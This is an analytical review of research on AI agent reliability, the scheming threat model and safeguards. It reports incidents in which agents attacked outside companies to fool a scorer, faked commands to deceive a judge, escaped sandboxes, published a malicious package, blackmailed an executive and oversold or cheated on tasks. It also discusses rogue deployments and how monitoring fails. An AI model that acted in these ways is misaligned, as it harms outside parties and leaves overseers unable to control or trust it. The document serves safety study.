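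Hägele and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that systems which steadily optimise a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible systems of the same general kind, so nobody should expect AI to become one without considerable effort. The critic replied that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet developers have built them. The team agreed, and said their point was that any useful property takes work. But AI companies are working hard on agents that can pursue long tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect the companies to fail.

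The main finding does not follow from the fact that models make more mistakes on harder tasks, although some readers thought this made it obvious. A model could make the same mistake every time, which would not raise error-incoherence. On a single question scored right or wrong, a falling success rate lowers error-incoherence. Long and short answers to the same question also differed greatly in error-incoherence, with almost no difference in accuracy.

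A separate critic accepted the finding but argued that it combines three failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of something it read early in a long run, never look for information that was one question or command away, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. To tell these apart, the critic proposed repeating the lost information just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more, and treating any remaining failures as errors of value. The critic predicted that lost information would explain most of the rise with length, but did not run the test.

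Agents have failed in each of these ways. Summer Yue's email agent lost an instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 did not check who had authorised its attack, and several models blackmailed an executive after writing that it was wrong. The proposed test may not clearly distinguish these three failures, because the effect of a correction on Mythos 5 may have depended on where the correction appeared in the record.

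### Consistency in longer agent runs

Several later studies that repeated whole agent runs found that agents often fail the same way each time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench tasks. On most tasks, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44% of its fixes worked, and on 19 tasks all five failed. Llama 4 submitted five failed fixes on 33 tasks.

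These counts imply that variation between runs accounted for at most about a quarter of GPT-5's error in this sample. Of its 139 failed runs, 95 were on tasks that it failed every time, which contributed no variance. The other 44 were on tasks it solved at least once in five attempts, where error-incoherence must have been between 0.2 and 0.8. Hägele and colleagues used different models and scored unit tests separately, so these results do not contradict theirs, but the results do show that random error need not dominate even on tasks that take many steps.

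Mehta attributes the repeated failures to misreadings of the bug report. GPT-5's failed fixes for the same task had an average textual overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different tasks. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change the same part of the program. Five runs is also a small sample, since a model with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail all five about a third of the time. Failures common to different models are better evidence of shared misreadings. On eight tasks, all four models failed every run, often because the obvious reading of the report pointed away from the real fault.

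Asking the agent to explain its understanding of the bug before changing anything barely helped. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65.2% to 64.8%. An agent that has misread the bug report repeats the misreading in its explanation.

Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but every model made needless edits, in the sense defined earlier, to the working code in 60% to 90% of runs. The agents may have believed the report without checking it, or they may have found no bug and been reluctant to submit an empty answer. The counts are consistent with both explanations, and neither requires a hidden goal.

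Other studies found more variation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. They measured the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. Each task's score equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so it depends on the same variance as error-incoherence but does not divide it by the error. A model that always fails and a model that always succeeds both score 1.

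Consistency was low in all 15 models, including some released in 2026, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. This gives some support to the claim that greater capability does not make models more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. They also warn that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals its user did not intend.

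How much agents vary depends on the tasks and on what researchers count. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites a benchmark of tool use in which 22.5% of model-task combinations had mixed outcomes and the rest came out the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action but varied their order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs and found that agents reliably used the same tools in the same order but varied the details of each request. Variation in the choice and order of tools predicted failure in those runs, while variation in the details was harmless. Two runs can therefore differ without either containing a random error.

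### Why agreement does not correct a shared belief

If errors were independent, asking several agents and taking the majority answer would remove most of them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula for what happens when they are not. Suppose *N* agents are each right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right. The variance of the share of agents that are right is

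*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*

The variance in the share of agents that are wrong shrinks towards zero as the group grows if their errors are uncorrelated. If any two agents' errors have a positive correlation *ρ*, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*, where *p* is each agent's probability of error.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which made ten copies equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. Using different models lowered the correlation to about 0.40, making ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

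This is consistent with the finding that pooling reduced o4-mini's variance. Hägele and colleagues held the question fixed, so any mistake shared by all the samples counted as bias, which pooling did not change. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

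Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked for shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They asked two models about pairs of opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers agree and contain no contradiction, so the check misses the error. The July agents' belief in the judge was an error of this kind. Comparing their answers would have shown broad agreement, and only evidence from outside the group, such as how the scorer was set up, could have shown that they were wrong.

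## Which assumptions of the scheming threat model survive

Agents that share a false belief can act as consistently as schemers, but the case for worrying about schemers assumes more than consistency. It assumes that the agent is right about its situation and about what its actions will achieve. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent has goals that conflict with what people want, and it cares about them beyond its current task.
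2. It understands its situation, including how people train and check it.
3. It chooses means that work.
4. It hides its goals and waits until it is likely to succeed.
5. If it succeeds, the harm is very great.

Carlsmith set out three requirements for scheming. The model must be aware of its situation, care about what happens after the current episode (roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well), and aim for high reward as part of a strategy for gaining power. In a 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith also assumed that an AI trying to take over acts rationally, sees a realistic chance of success, and is fairly well calibrated, meaning its estimate of that chance is roughly right. Carlsmith noted that these assumptions could be relaxed, but thought the main worry about power-seeking AI should be compatible with them.

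### Goals that conflict with ours

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* shows that the first premise requires training to give a model preferences about outcomes that hold in every context and outlast the episode, and requires the model to plan its actions to satisfy them. The paper accepts that developers are training AI to be coherent in a given setting and good at getting around obstacles, but finds the arguments for these stronger assumptions unconvincing.

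The July agents fit the premise only partly. They wanted to pass a task that people had given them, and that goal normally ended with the run. But some gave up their own runs to help agents that would still be working afterwards, so they cared about something beyond their own episode. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that training might have given groups of agents a shared reward. If so, training rewarded helping other agents, so this help is weak evidence of a long-term goal.

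Ryan Greenblatt's account of everyday misbehaviour does not need a long-term goal either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Greenblatt published in April 2026, draws mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On hard tasks, the models often oversold their results, skipped difficult parts and cheated without making this clear. Greenblatt called this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and attributed it mostly to a mixture of habits that scored well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. A schemer would have had reason to keep pretending, but the quick admission also suggests that the model may have known, at some level, that its report was misleading.

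This account fits the July agents less well. They studied the scorer, formed hypotheses about it and organised hundreds of agents to defeat it. Nobody had trained them to attack Hugging Face, so Cotra thought they combined instincts from training, such as an eagerness to use improvised message boards, with a general ability to plan.

Even so, the agents didn't need to be schemers. Carlsmith accepted that a model wanting only reward on its current episode might fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, if that would get it the reward. A long episode makes this more likely. Severe misconduct therefore requires the agent to put some goal ahead of the limits people set, but that goal can be as ordinary as passing a test.

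Greenblatt did not find this reassuring, for two reasons. Models could learn to pursue apparent success over longer and longer periods, tampering with whatever people would later use to judge them, until taking control became the best way to protect the score. Developers also tend to keep models that score well in training and behave well in use, and a schemer can do both by exploiting the training process and hiding this tendency elsewhere.

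### Understanding the situation

An agent can know a lot about its situation and still be wrong about the detail that matters. The July agents knew which evaluation they were in and had read the paper describing it. This partial knowledge may have done more harm than ignorance, because an agent that had never heard of the judge might have just submitted its flag.

The agents also tried hard to score well on an evaluation, although evaluations do not update the model and so the score could not benefit them. When Patel asked why, Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only when it thought it was in training would be useless to customers, so its developer would keep training until it got one that tried hard everywhere. If this is right, the drive to pass does not depend on a belief about reward, and telling an agent that its score has no consequences might not weaken that drive.

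Claude Mythos 5 made a more basic mistake when it took the real internet for part of an exercise. A schemer must be able to tell a test from the real world to know when to misbehave, but Mythos 5 published a malicious package without telling them apart.

### Choosing means that work

False causal beliefs directly contradict the third premise. Carlsmith described how training might produce such a belief. Suppose a model wants to make paperclips and believes that performing well in training will protect this goal. The belief may be false, since training may keep changing the model's goals however well it performs. Training could still reinforce the belief, because the belief gives the model a reason to aim for high scores.

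Carlsmith thought that some mistakes of this kind would make scheming less worrying. The paperclip schemer might cause trouble early in training, but by the end its developers would have a model whose only goal was reward. The July agents' mistake offered no such protection, because it left their goal intact and gave them a reason to attack.

Carlsmith also considered AIs that seek power without a clear idea of what they want it for. Some July agents broke into Hugging Face in the vague hope of finding something interesting. Such an agent's beliefs are hard to correct because it may not have a definite belief about how the attack will help.

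Other agents have chosen means that worked. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in a simulated laboratory, and its beliefs about the software and its colleagues were correct. The third premise is therefore true of some agents in some settings. An AI would need accurate beliefs to carry out a long takeover plan, but it could start an attack without them.

### Hiding and waiting

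Carlsmith considers schemers the scariest kind of misaligned model, largely because they would pretend to be well-behaved on the tests meant to expose them. Whether a schemer waits depends on how it estimates its chances. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and continuing to behave is worth *W*, which includes the chance of a better opportunity later. The agent acts now if

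*q* > *W*

where *q* is the agent's estimate of its chance of success. The real chance is *p*. If *W* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.05, an agent with an accurate estimate waits. An agent that estimates its chance at 0.6 attacks, and fails 19 times out of 20.

Suppose 1,000 agents are in this position. None would attack if they all judged their chances correctly, but the ten with the worst judgement are overconfident enough to try. Each of the ten has only a 5% chance of success. If their attempts are independent, though, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

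The July agents did try to hide, but from a judge that wasn't there. They tested ways of faking commands in their transcripts to fool it, and barely thought about the people who might be watching. This kind of inattention had already exposed other OpenAI agents. Wijk and colleagues report that agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage on July 4, which led OpenAI to investigate and erase their message board. By July 8 agents had built another. According to Cotra, the agents that gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster on July 19 acted so conspicuously that security staff quickly noticed and shut them down.

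Frequent careless errors can also make scheming harder to detect. Cotra pointed out that because AI agents make so many strange errors, an investigator who found a misleading analysis would probably blame carelessness. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and said they might not have noticed if the model had deliberately misled them.

### What different safety arguments leave out

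A developer can argue that a model is safe by denying a premise of the scheming threat model. Each such argument rules out some kinds of harm, but an agent with mistaken causal beliefs may still cause others.

| Safety argument | What it can exclude | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no long-term goals | Scheming for later power | Harm done to complete an assigned task |
| It doesn't understand its situation | Well-timed deception of its overseers | Harm by an agent that is confused about where it is |
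| It could not succeed | Harm that requires success | Harm done during a failed attempt |
| It would gain nothing | Attempts by an agent that knows this | Attempts by an agent that wrongly expects to gain |
| It would wait | Early attempts by a well-calibrated agent | Early attempts by an overconfident agent |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains an argument from inability. METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and protect it against attempts to stop it. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

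A lasting takeover by those agents is therefore unlikely, but a rogue deployment can do a lot of damage before people shut it down. The July attack never gave the agents the way past the scorer that they wanted, but Hugging Face still had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters, according to Patel's account of the company's technical report.

An argument about an agent's incentives has to start from what the agent believes they are, which developers often know less well than the real incentives. Before July, it would have been correct to say that OpenAI's agents had nothing to gain by attacking Hugging Face, but they attacked because they believed they did have something to gain. Similarly, better security lowers *p*, the real chance of success, but it deters an agent only if it also lowers *q*, the agent's estimate of that chance.

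Developers also appeal to a model's record. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak and worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

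An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's machine during a test in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August. The break-in was not a catastrophe and did not happen in public use, so METR's conclusion may still be correct. But a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence for that conclusion when incidents can go unnoticed for seven months.

### How bad judgement can protect people

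A takeover would probably need a long series of good decisions, and a mistaken agent is likely to get one of them wrong. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and any serious misjudgement ruins it. An agent that judges each step correctly 90% of the time completes the plan about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 98%, it succeeds about 36% of the time. For a harmful act that takes only one step, the same improvement raises the chance of success from 90% to 98%.

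The example is artificial, because real agents can recover from some mistakes. But it suggests that poor judgement protects much better against long plans than against simple destructive acts. It also suggests that this protection could disappear quickly, since a modest improvement in judgement makes long plans far more likely to work.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the AI safety campaign group Secure AI Now, describes this kind of protection when it summarises METR's assessment. It says that possible rogue deployments are weak because the models lack strategic judgement and reliability, and warns that this gap is narrowing.

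Records of earlier incidents suggest that misbehaving agents were easy to catch. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which covers cases up to March 2026, includes 25 in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and used some deception. Only five of these agents took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. None effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught them all. By July, agents were faking commands in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this, but could not rule out subtler cases.

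### The dispute over the 2026 incidents

Some experts think the 2026 incidents mainly show that people set up their tests badly. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees them as a new form of reward hacking. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. On this view, saying an AI "went rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible, and the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

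Human decisions contributed to every major incident. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, Anthropic's tests had an accidental internet connection, and the UK AI Security Institute had no monitoring designed for its evaluation. But Mitchell's summary leaves out whom the agents hacked. OpenAI had told each agent to exploit one flaw in one program, and agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. Some of the agents in the Institute's tests attacked outsiders even though they could have solved their task properly. The misconduct also seems to extend beyond hacking tasks. Cotra mentioned another OpenAI case in which an agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task broke out of its containment and cheated.

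Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies scheming, put more weight on the agents' conduct. He told Scientific American that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when these seemed useful. AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this and still haven't managed to, which suggests that the behaviour is hard to train out. He added that the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

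Later results give some reason for optimism, since in simulations Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did. But the newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so their willingness to attack outsiders may have fallen less than the results suggest.

Cotra predicted how agents' judgement would change, which neither Mitchell nor Hobbhahn did in that article. Cotra called the July agents' lack of interest in humans one of the most comforting aspects of the incident, but thinks it was probably "context-specific and pretty fragile". The same models write poetry and give relationship advice, so they can reason about people when a task calls for it. They also seem to have taken their ideas about the scorer from the ExploitGym paper.

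Cotra expects that if the paper had said people would check for cheating, the agents would have tried just as ambitiously to deceive those people. The agents might have read employees' messages to see whether anyone had noticed them, and limited their network traffic to avoid attention. Cotra doesn't think this would have been harder than what they did. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test part of it by giving GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, a version of the paper that describes human reviewers.

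Either better set-ups or better-behaved agents would have prevented much of the harm, so the evidence fits both explanations. But if faulty test environments are the main problem, sealing them should largely solve it, whereas if the main problem is agents' willingness to take harmful actions, they will also cause harm where they need internet access to do their work. The British incident supports the second prediction, since the institute had deliberately provided that access.

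### What greater capability changes

More capable agents should be better at finding out which actions work, but only if evidence is available and they look for it. The July agents soon dropped their theories about resets, which events contradicted. They kept their belief in the judge, which nothing they saw could test, and their skill at hacking did not provide the missing feedback.

Capability also doesn't guarantee that an agent will read the evidence fairly. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models to conclude that its victim was simulated. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, severe harm showed no steady trend across generations. Mythos 5 did it far more often than the older Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These models differed in training as well as ability, so the comparison cannot show the effect of capability alone.

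Greenblatt's experience suggests that some improvements make a failure appear only in longer tasks. Opus 4.5 often stopped before finishing a large task and reported the task as done. Opus 4.6 did this less, partly because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, grew from 200,000 tokens to a million. The problem still tended to appear after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens.

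In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that such misbehaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts were for tasks as hard for future models as the original tasks were for the models of that time. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to check. Developers have trouble rewarding accurate beliefs on such work because they may not know which beliefs are accurate.

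The evidence is clearer that harmful attempts have grown more ambitious. Cotra said that six months to a year before the July attack, a typical reward hack involved an agent spending minutes editing the tests for its own software. In early 2026, METR saw a single agent spend hours trying to hack into METR's systems after accidentally crashing a service that its task needed. The July agents worked together for days and seemed prepared to continue for weeks.

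Greater capability therefore seems to help agents abandon false beliefs that they can easily test, but also to make acting on the remaining ones more harmful. Whether total harm rises depends on which effect is larger, and no published experiment has measured both.

### Including mistaken agents in a risk estimate

A risk estimate can include schemers and mistaken agents in the same formula:

expected harm = *N* × P(attempt) × Σ P(outcome | attempt) × harm(outcome)

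*N* is the number of opportunities agents have to do harm, and the sum runs over everything that might happen once an agent tries. METR's assessment has useful headings for estimating the terms. It defines motive as whether agents might attempt harmful actions, so an attempt counts even if it makes no sense. How far an attempt gets depends on means (what agents can do) and opportunity (whether safeguards would allow it).

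The figures in this example are invented:

| Outcome of an attempt | Chance | Harm | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets what it wanted | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| It does damage but doesn't get what it wanted | 39% | 10 | 3.9 |
| Safeguards stop it early | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The expected harm per attempt is 13.96 units. If a developer makes success impossible, the agents that would have succeeded do ordinary damage instead, and the expected harm per attempt falls to 4.06 units, 29% of the original figure. If false beliefs also make attempts four times as common, total harm rises to 16.24 units, more than before the developer's change.

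When an agent wants power, the worst outcome is that it succeeds. The July agents wanted to fool a scorer, and fooling it would have added little to the harm of breaking into Hugging Face. An estimate of harm therefore has to count the harm from an agent's actions as well as the harm from achieving its goal.

The chance of an attempt depends on what the agent believes:

P(attempt) = Σ P(belief) × P(attempt | belief)

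Belief-correction tests can help estimate the last term. For Anthropic's internal research model, that term was 100% when the inserted thought said the internet was simulated and zero when it said the target was real. When the model investigated for itself, it concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. If it would have stopped in all the other cases, its chance of carrying on was about 75%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different points in the run.

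Attempt rates vary too much between situations for one number to cover them all. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in the British tests, or 21%, included unsanctioned actions against outsiders. Anthropic's first search found six such runs in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500, but most of the 141,000 probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone. *N* should therefore count opportunities rather than runs.

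Carlsmith's estimate of about 25%, later lowered to perhaps 20%, is the probability that a certain kind of training produces a schemer. It is not the missing number either, because a schemer may never find a good enough opportunity to act, and a model that is not a schemer may attack by mistake.

Expected harm also doesn't show whether attempts come one at a time or all at once. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of attacking and decide independently, the average is one attack. If they all act on the same belief, the average is still one, but it comes from a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 attack together. A group can also do things its members could not do separately, as the July agents did, so the harm from 1,000 simultaneous attacks may be much more than 1,000 times the harm from one.

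## Which safeguards work against which failure

The harm agents do depends on how often they attempt something harmful and how much damage each attempt does. Developers can make attempts rarer by correcting an agent's beliefs, fixing its task or changing the agent through training. They can also limit the damage, whatever the agent believes or wants. The ratings in this table are judgements, because developers have tested most of these safeguards on only a few incidents, and never on a known schemer.

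| Safeguard | Honest mistake | Motivated reasoning | Random error | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements about scope and scoring | Strong if recent and clear | Partial; the agent may find another excuse | Weak | Weak; may help the schemer |
| Removing impossible tasks | Partial | Partial; removes much of the pressure | Weak | Weak |
| A penalty-free way to stop | Strong if the agent knows it is stuck | Partial; works best early | Weak | Weak |
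| Training that rewards stopping | Partial | Partial; the best-supported remedy | Weak | Uncertain; a schemer could play along |
| Checking actions against the request | Strong unless the evidence is false | Partial | Strong against slips | Weak |
| Majority vote among copies | Weak if they share the mistake | Weak if they share the bias | Strong | Weak |
| Isolation and limited permissions | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial; a capable agent may get out |
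| Backups | Strong against lost data | Strong against lost data | Strong against lost data | Partial; the agent may target them |
| Human confirmation | Strong if the person knows the facts | Partial; the excuse may persuade | Strong | Partial; the agent may mislead |
| Automatic blocking of actions | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Partial | Partial; the excuse may persuade | Weak | Depends on what the agent writes |

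### Why feedback matters

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives a general account of accidents caused by mistaken beliefs. She treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of how the process works and its current state. The controller uses the model to choose its actions, and feedback keeps the model accurate. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches the real process, even if every component works as designed.

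NASA's loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. The most likely explanation is that the sensors registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown, so the software switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Switching them off would have been correct if the craft had landed.

An AI agent is also a controller in this sense. The July agents got feedback on their theories about resets but none on their theories about the judge, because their runs ended when they submitted an answer. If they could have seen the result of a submission and carried on, they would have learned from submitting a single generated flag that no judge was rejecting such answers. But a dishonest agent would also learn from this feedback which cheats work, so evaluators have a reason to withhold it.

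The people supervising agents are also controllers, and their models can be wrong. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the store crashed on July 4, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Anthropic mistakenly believed its partner's test environment had no internet connection. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which gives supervisors the feedback they lacked.

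Feedback makes an agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has. It can correct the agent's false belief about a check or a target, but it doesn't make the agent care more about the people it might hurt.

### Stating what is in scope

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic now wants every prompt for such a test to list the targets, permitted actions and network limits. It also wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim would be false and mislead the agent.

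A clear instruction can quickly lose much of its effect. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 near points where it had taken harmful actions, after adding a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it read. The rate fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

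A harness could repeat the scope before every action, so the reminder is always recent. This might also have helped Summer Yue's email agent, which lost its instruction to wait for approval. But reminders may become less effective when repeated, and these replays measured only single reminders.

A scope reminder can work even if the agent's belief stays false, because an agent that mistakes a real company for a simulation can still notice that the company isn't on its list of permitted targets. But the agent must be somewhat willing to obey the reminder. Many July agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway.

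They may have disobeyed because their instructions said so little about limits. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the harness and system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could reduce the rate to less than 1% of its original level. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

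Even a hundredfold reduction can leave many attacks when a developer runs a very large number of agents. If 10,000 of 50,000 agents (20%) would attack without this protection, 100 would still attack with it, and they might persuade others.

### Telling the truth about scoring

Telling agents how their evaluators will score them might seem a simple remedy for the July attack. Its effect would depend on whether the agent wants to cheat and on how the evaluators will actually score it.

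In the earlier worked example, attacking another company seemed to raise an agent's chance of passing by 16.6 percentage points, because the agent was 90% sure there was a check. If the evaluators had told it there was no check, it would have submitted its forbidden answer at once. Telling it the truth would have protected the other company, but the agent would still have cheated and its score would have been meaningless.

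If the check is real, telling the agent so makes matters worse. Submitting the answer at once now gives it no chance of passing. If *q* is its estimate of the chance that an attack reveals a way round the check, attacking gives it a chance of

0.95 × *q*

The 0.95 is the chance that the attack does not end the agent's run first. With the earlier value of 0.2 for *q*, the advantage of attacking rises from 16.6 to 19 points. A warning that the check is hard to beat would lower *q*, but attacking still has some advantage as long as *q* is above zero, because an agent with no honest way to pass will fail if it doesn't attack.

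The evaluators could instead reward honesty by giving partial credit *r* to an agent that reports that it could not solve the task. An agent that is certain of the check then has no reason to attack if *r* is above 0.19, and the agent that was only 90% sure has none if *r* is above 0.266. However, this credit can also lead agents to give up on tasks they could have solved. With *r* at 0.3, an agent with a 25% chance of solving its task honestly would score better on average by quitting. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the credit only for impossible tasks, but then they have to know which tasks are impossible.

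Telling a model the truth also may not remove a habit it learned in training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, which was still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that did not. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model. A correction would help if the model wrote the notes because it believed someone was reviewing its work, but not if it wrote them because they had scored well before.

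### Impossible tasks and a way to stop

Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents given a broken or impossible task often look for another way to complete it. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the July message board had never been solved by any model, so removing such tasks would have removed most of the demand for outside help. But evaluators need some tasks that no model has solved yet to measure progress, and they do not always know which of those have a solution.

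A task can also become impossible partway through. Anthropic's internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target. Checking the tasks in advance would not have caught either problem, so agents also need a way to stop.

Anthropic tested one safeguard by replaying the research model's run with an added instruction. It told the model that it could use a command to end the task without penalty if it thought a failure in its environment had made the task impossible and gave a valid reason. When Anthropic restarted the run from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted it from the later point where the model was considering whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns only 40% of the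 time.

By the later point, the model had taken more than 100 further actions and was working on a new way to finish the task. The edited record also made it appear that the model had known about the exit all along without using it, which may have encouraged it to carry on. Either way, an exit seems to work best when the agent first meets the obstacle, before it has committed to a workaround. The exit also has to function, unlike the command that the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to use.

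An exit is less attractive to an agent that thinks it can still succeed. Mythos 5 had a plan that might have led to its flag, so it had no obvious reason to declare the task impossible. The July agents thought the permitted route was closed, but they also thought they could pass if they found a way to fool the judge. An exit would have spared them punishment without giving them a passing score, so it might not have tempted those that cared mainly about passing.

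### Training agents to stop

Developers can also train an agent to accept failure. Anthropic takes an ordinary training task, makes it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Because Anthropic adds the obstacle itself, it knows that giving up is right and avoids rewarding models for abandoning tasks they could have solved.

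To measure the effect, Anthropic compared two models it had trained from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5. It scored both models and the partly trained version on its test for biased reasoning, where lower scores are better.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point, partway through training | about 5.2 | 6 |
| Mythos 5 as released | about 4.1 | 4 |
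| Version with more training of this kind | about 2.8 | 2 |

The released model had improved by about 1.1 points without the extra training, and the version with the extra training did better by about another 1.3 points. The test is small, and a model grades it. It also measures how models reason, so it does not show how much harm the extra training would have prevented.

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5 for release, it had early versions of a few such tasks. It doubted their quality, had little evidence that they would help, and had weak evidence that they made models lazy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and another without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks this was a mistake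 and doubts that the tasks caused the laziness.

The released version also differed in that its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. An agent that is unsure whether it is allowed to attack a company should ask, but one trained to ask less may carry on. Anthropic has not reported whether this change affected the later incidents.

Better training does not necessarily make a model cautious in every situation. Anthropic gave newer models the records of the incidents, cut off just before a harmful action, and watched what they did next. After Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. But once the research model had begun to attack neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never stopped, while Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped about three-quarters of the time. These replays lasted only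 one turn and began with another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of what the newer models would do on their own.

The improvement extends beyond hacking exercises. In simulated software and data tasks that were impossible to finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects this is mainly because it removed training tasks that rewarded cheating, but it has not confirmed this.

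OpenAI is similarly adding reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour during training, and it is training agents to be wary of messages from unverified sources. The second change is directly relevant to the July attack, in which hundreds of agents took another agent's guess about the judge as fact. Neither change reliably protects against a schemer, which could learn to behave well in training while keeping its goals.

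### Checking actions before they happen

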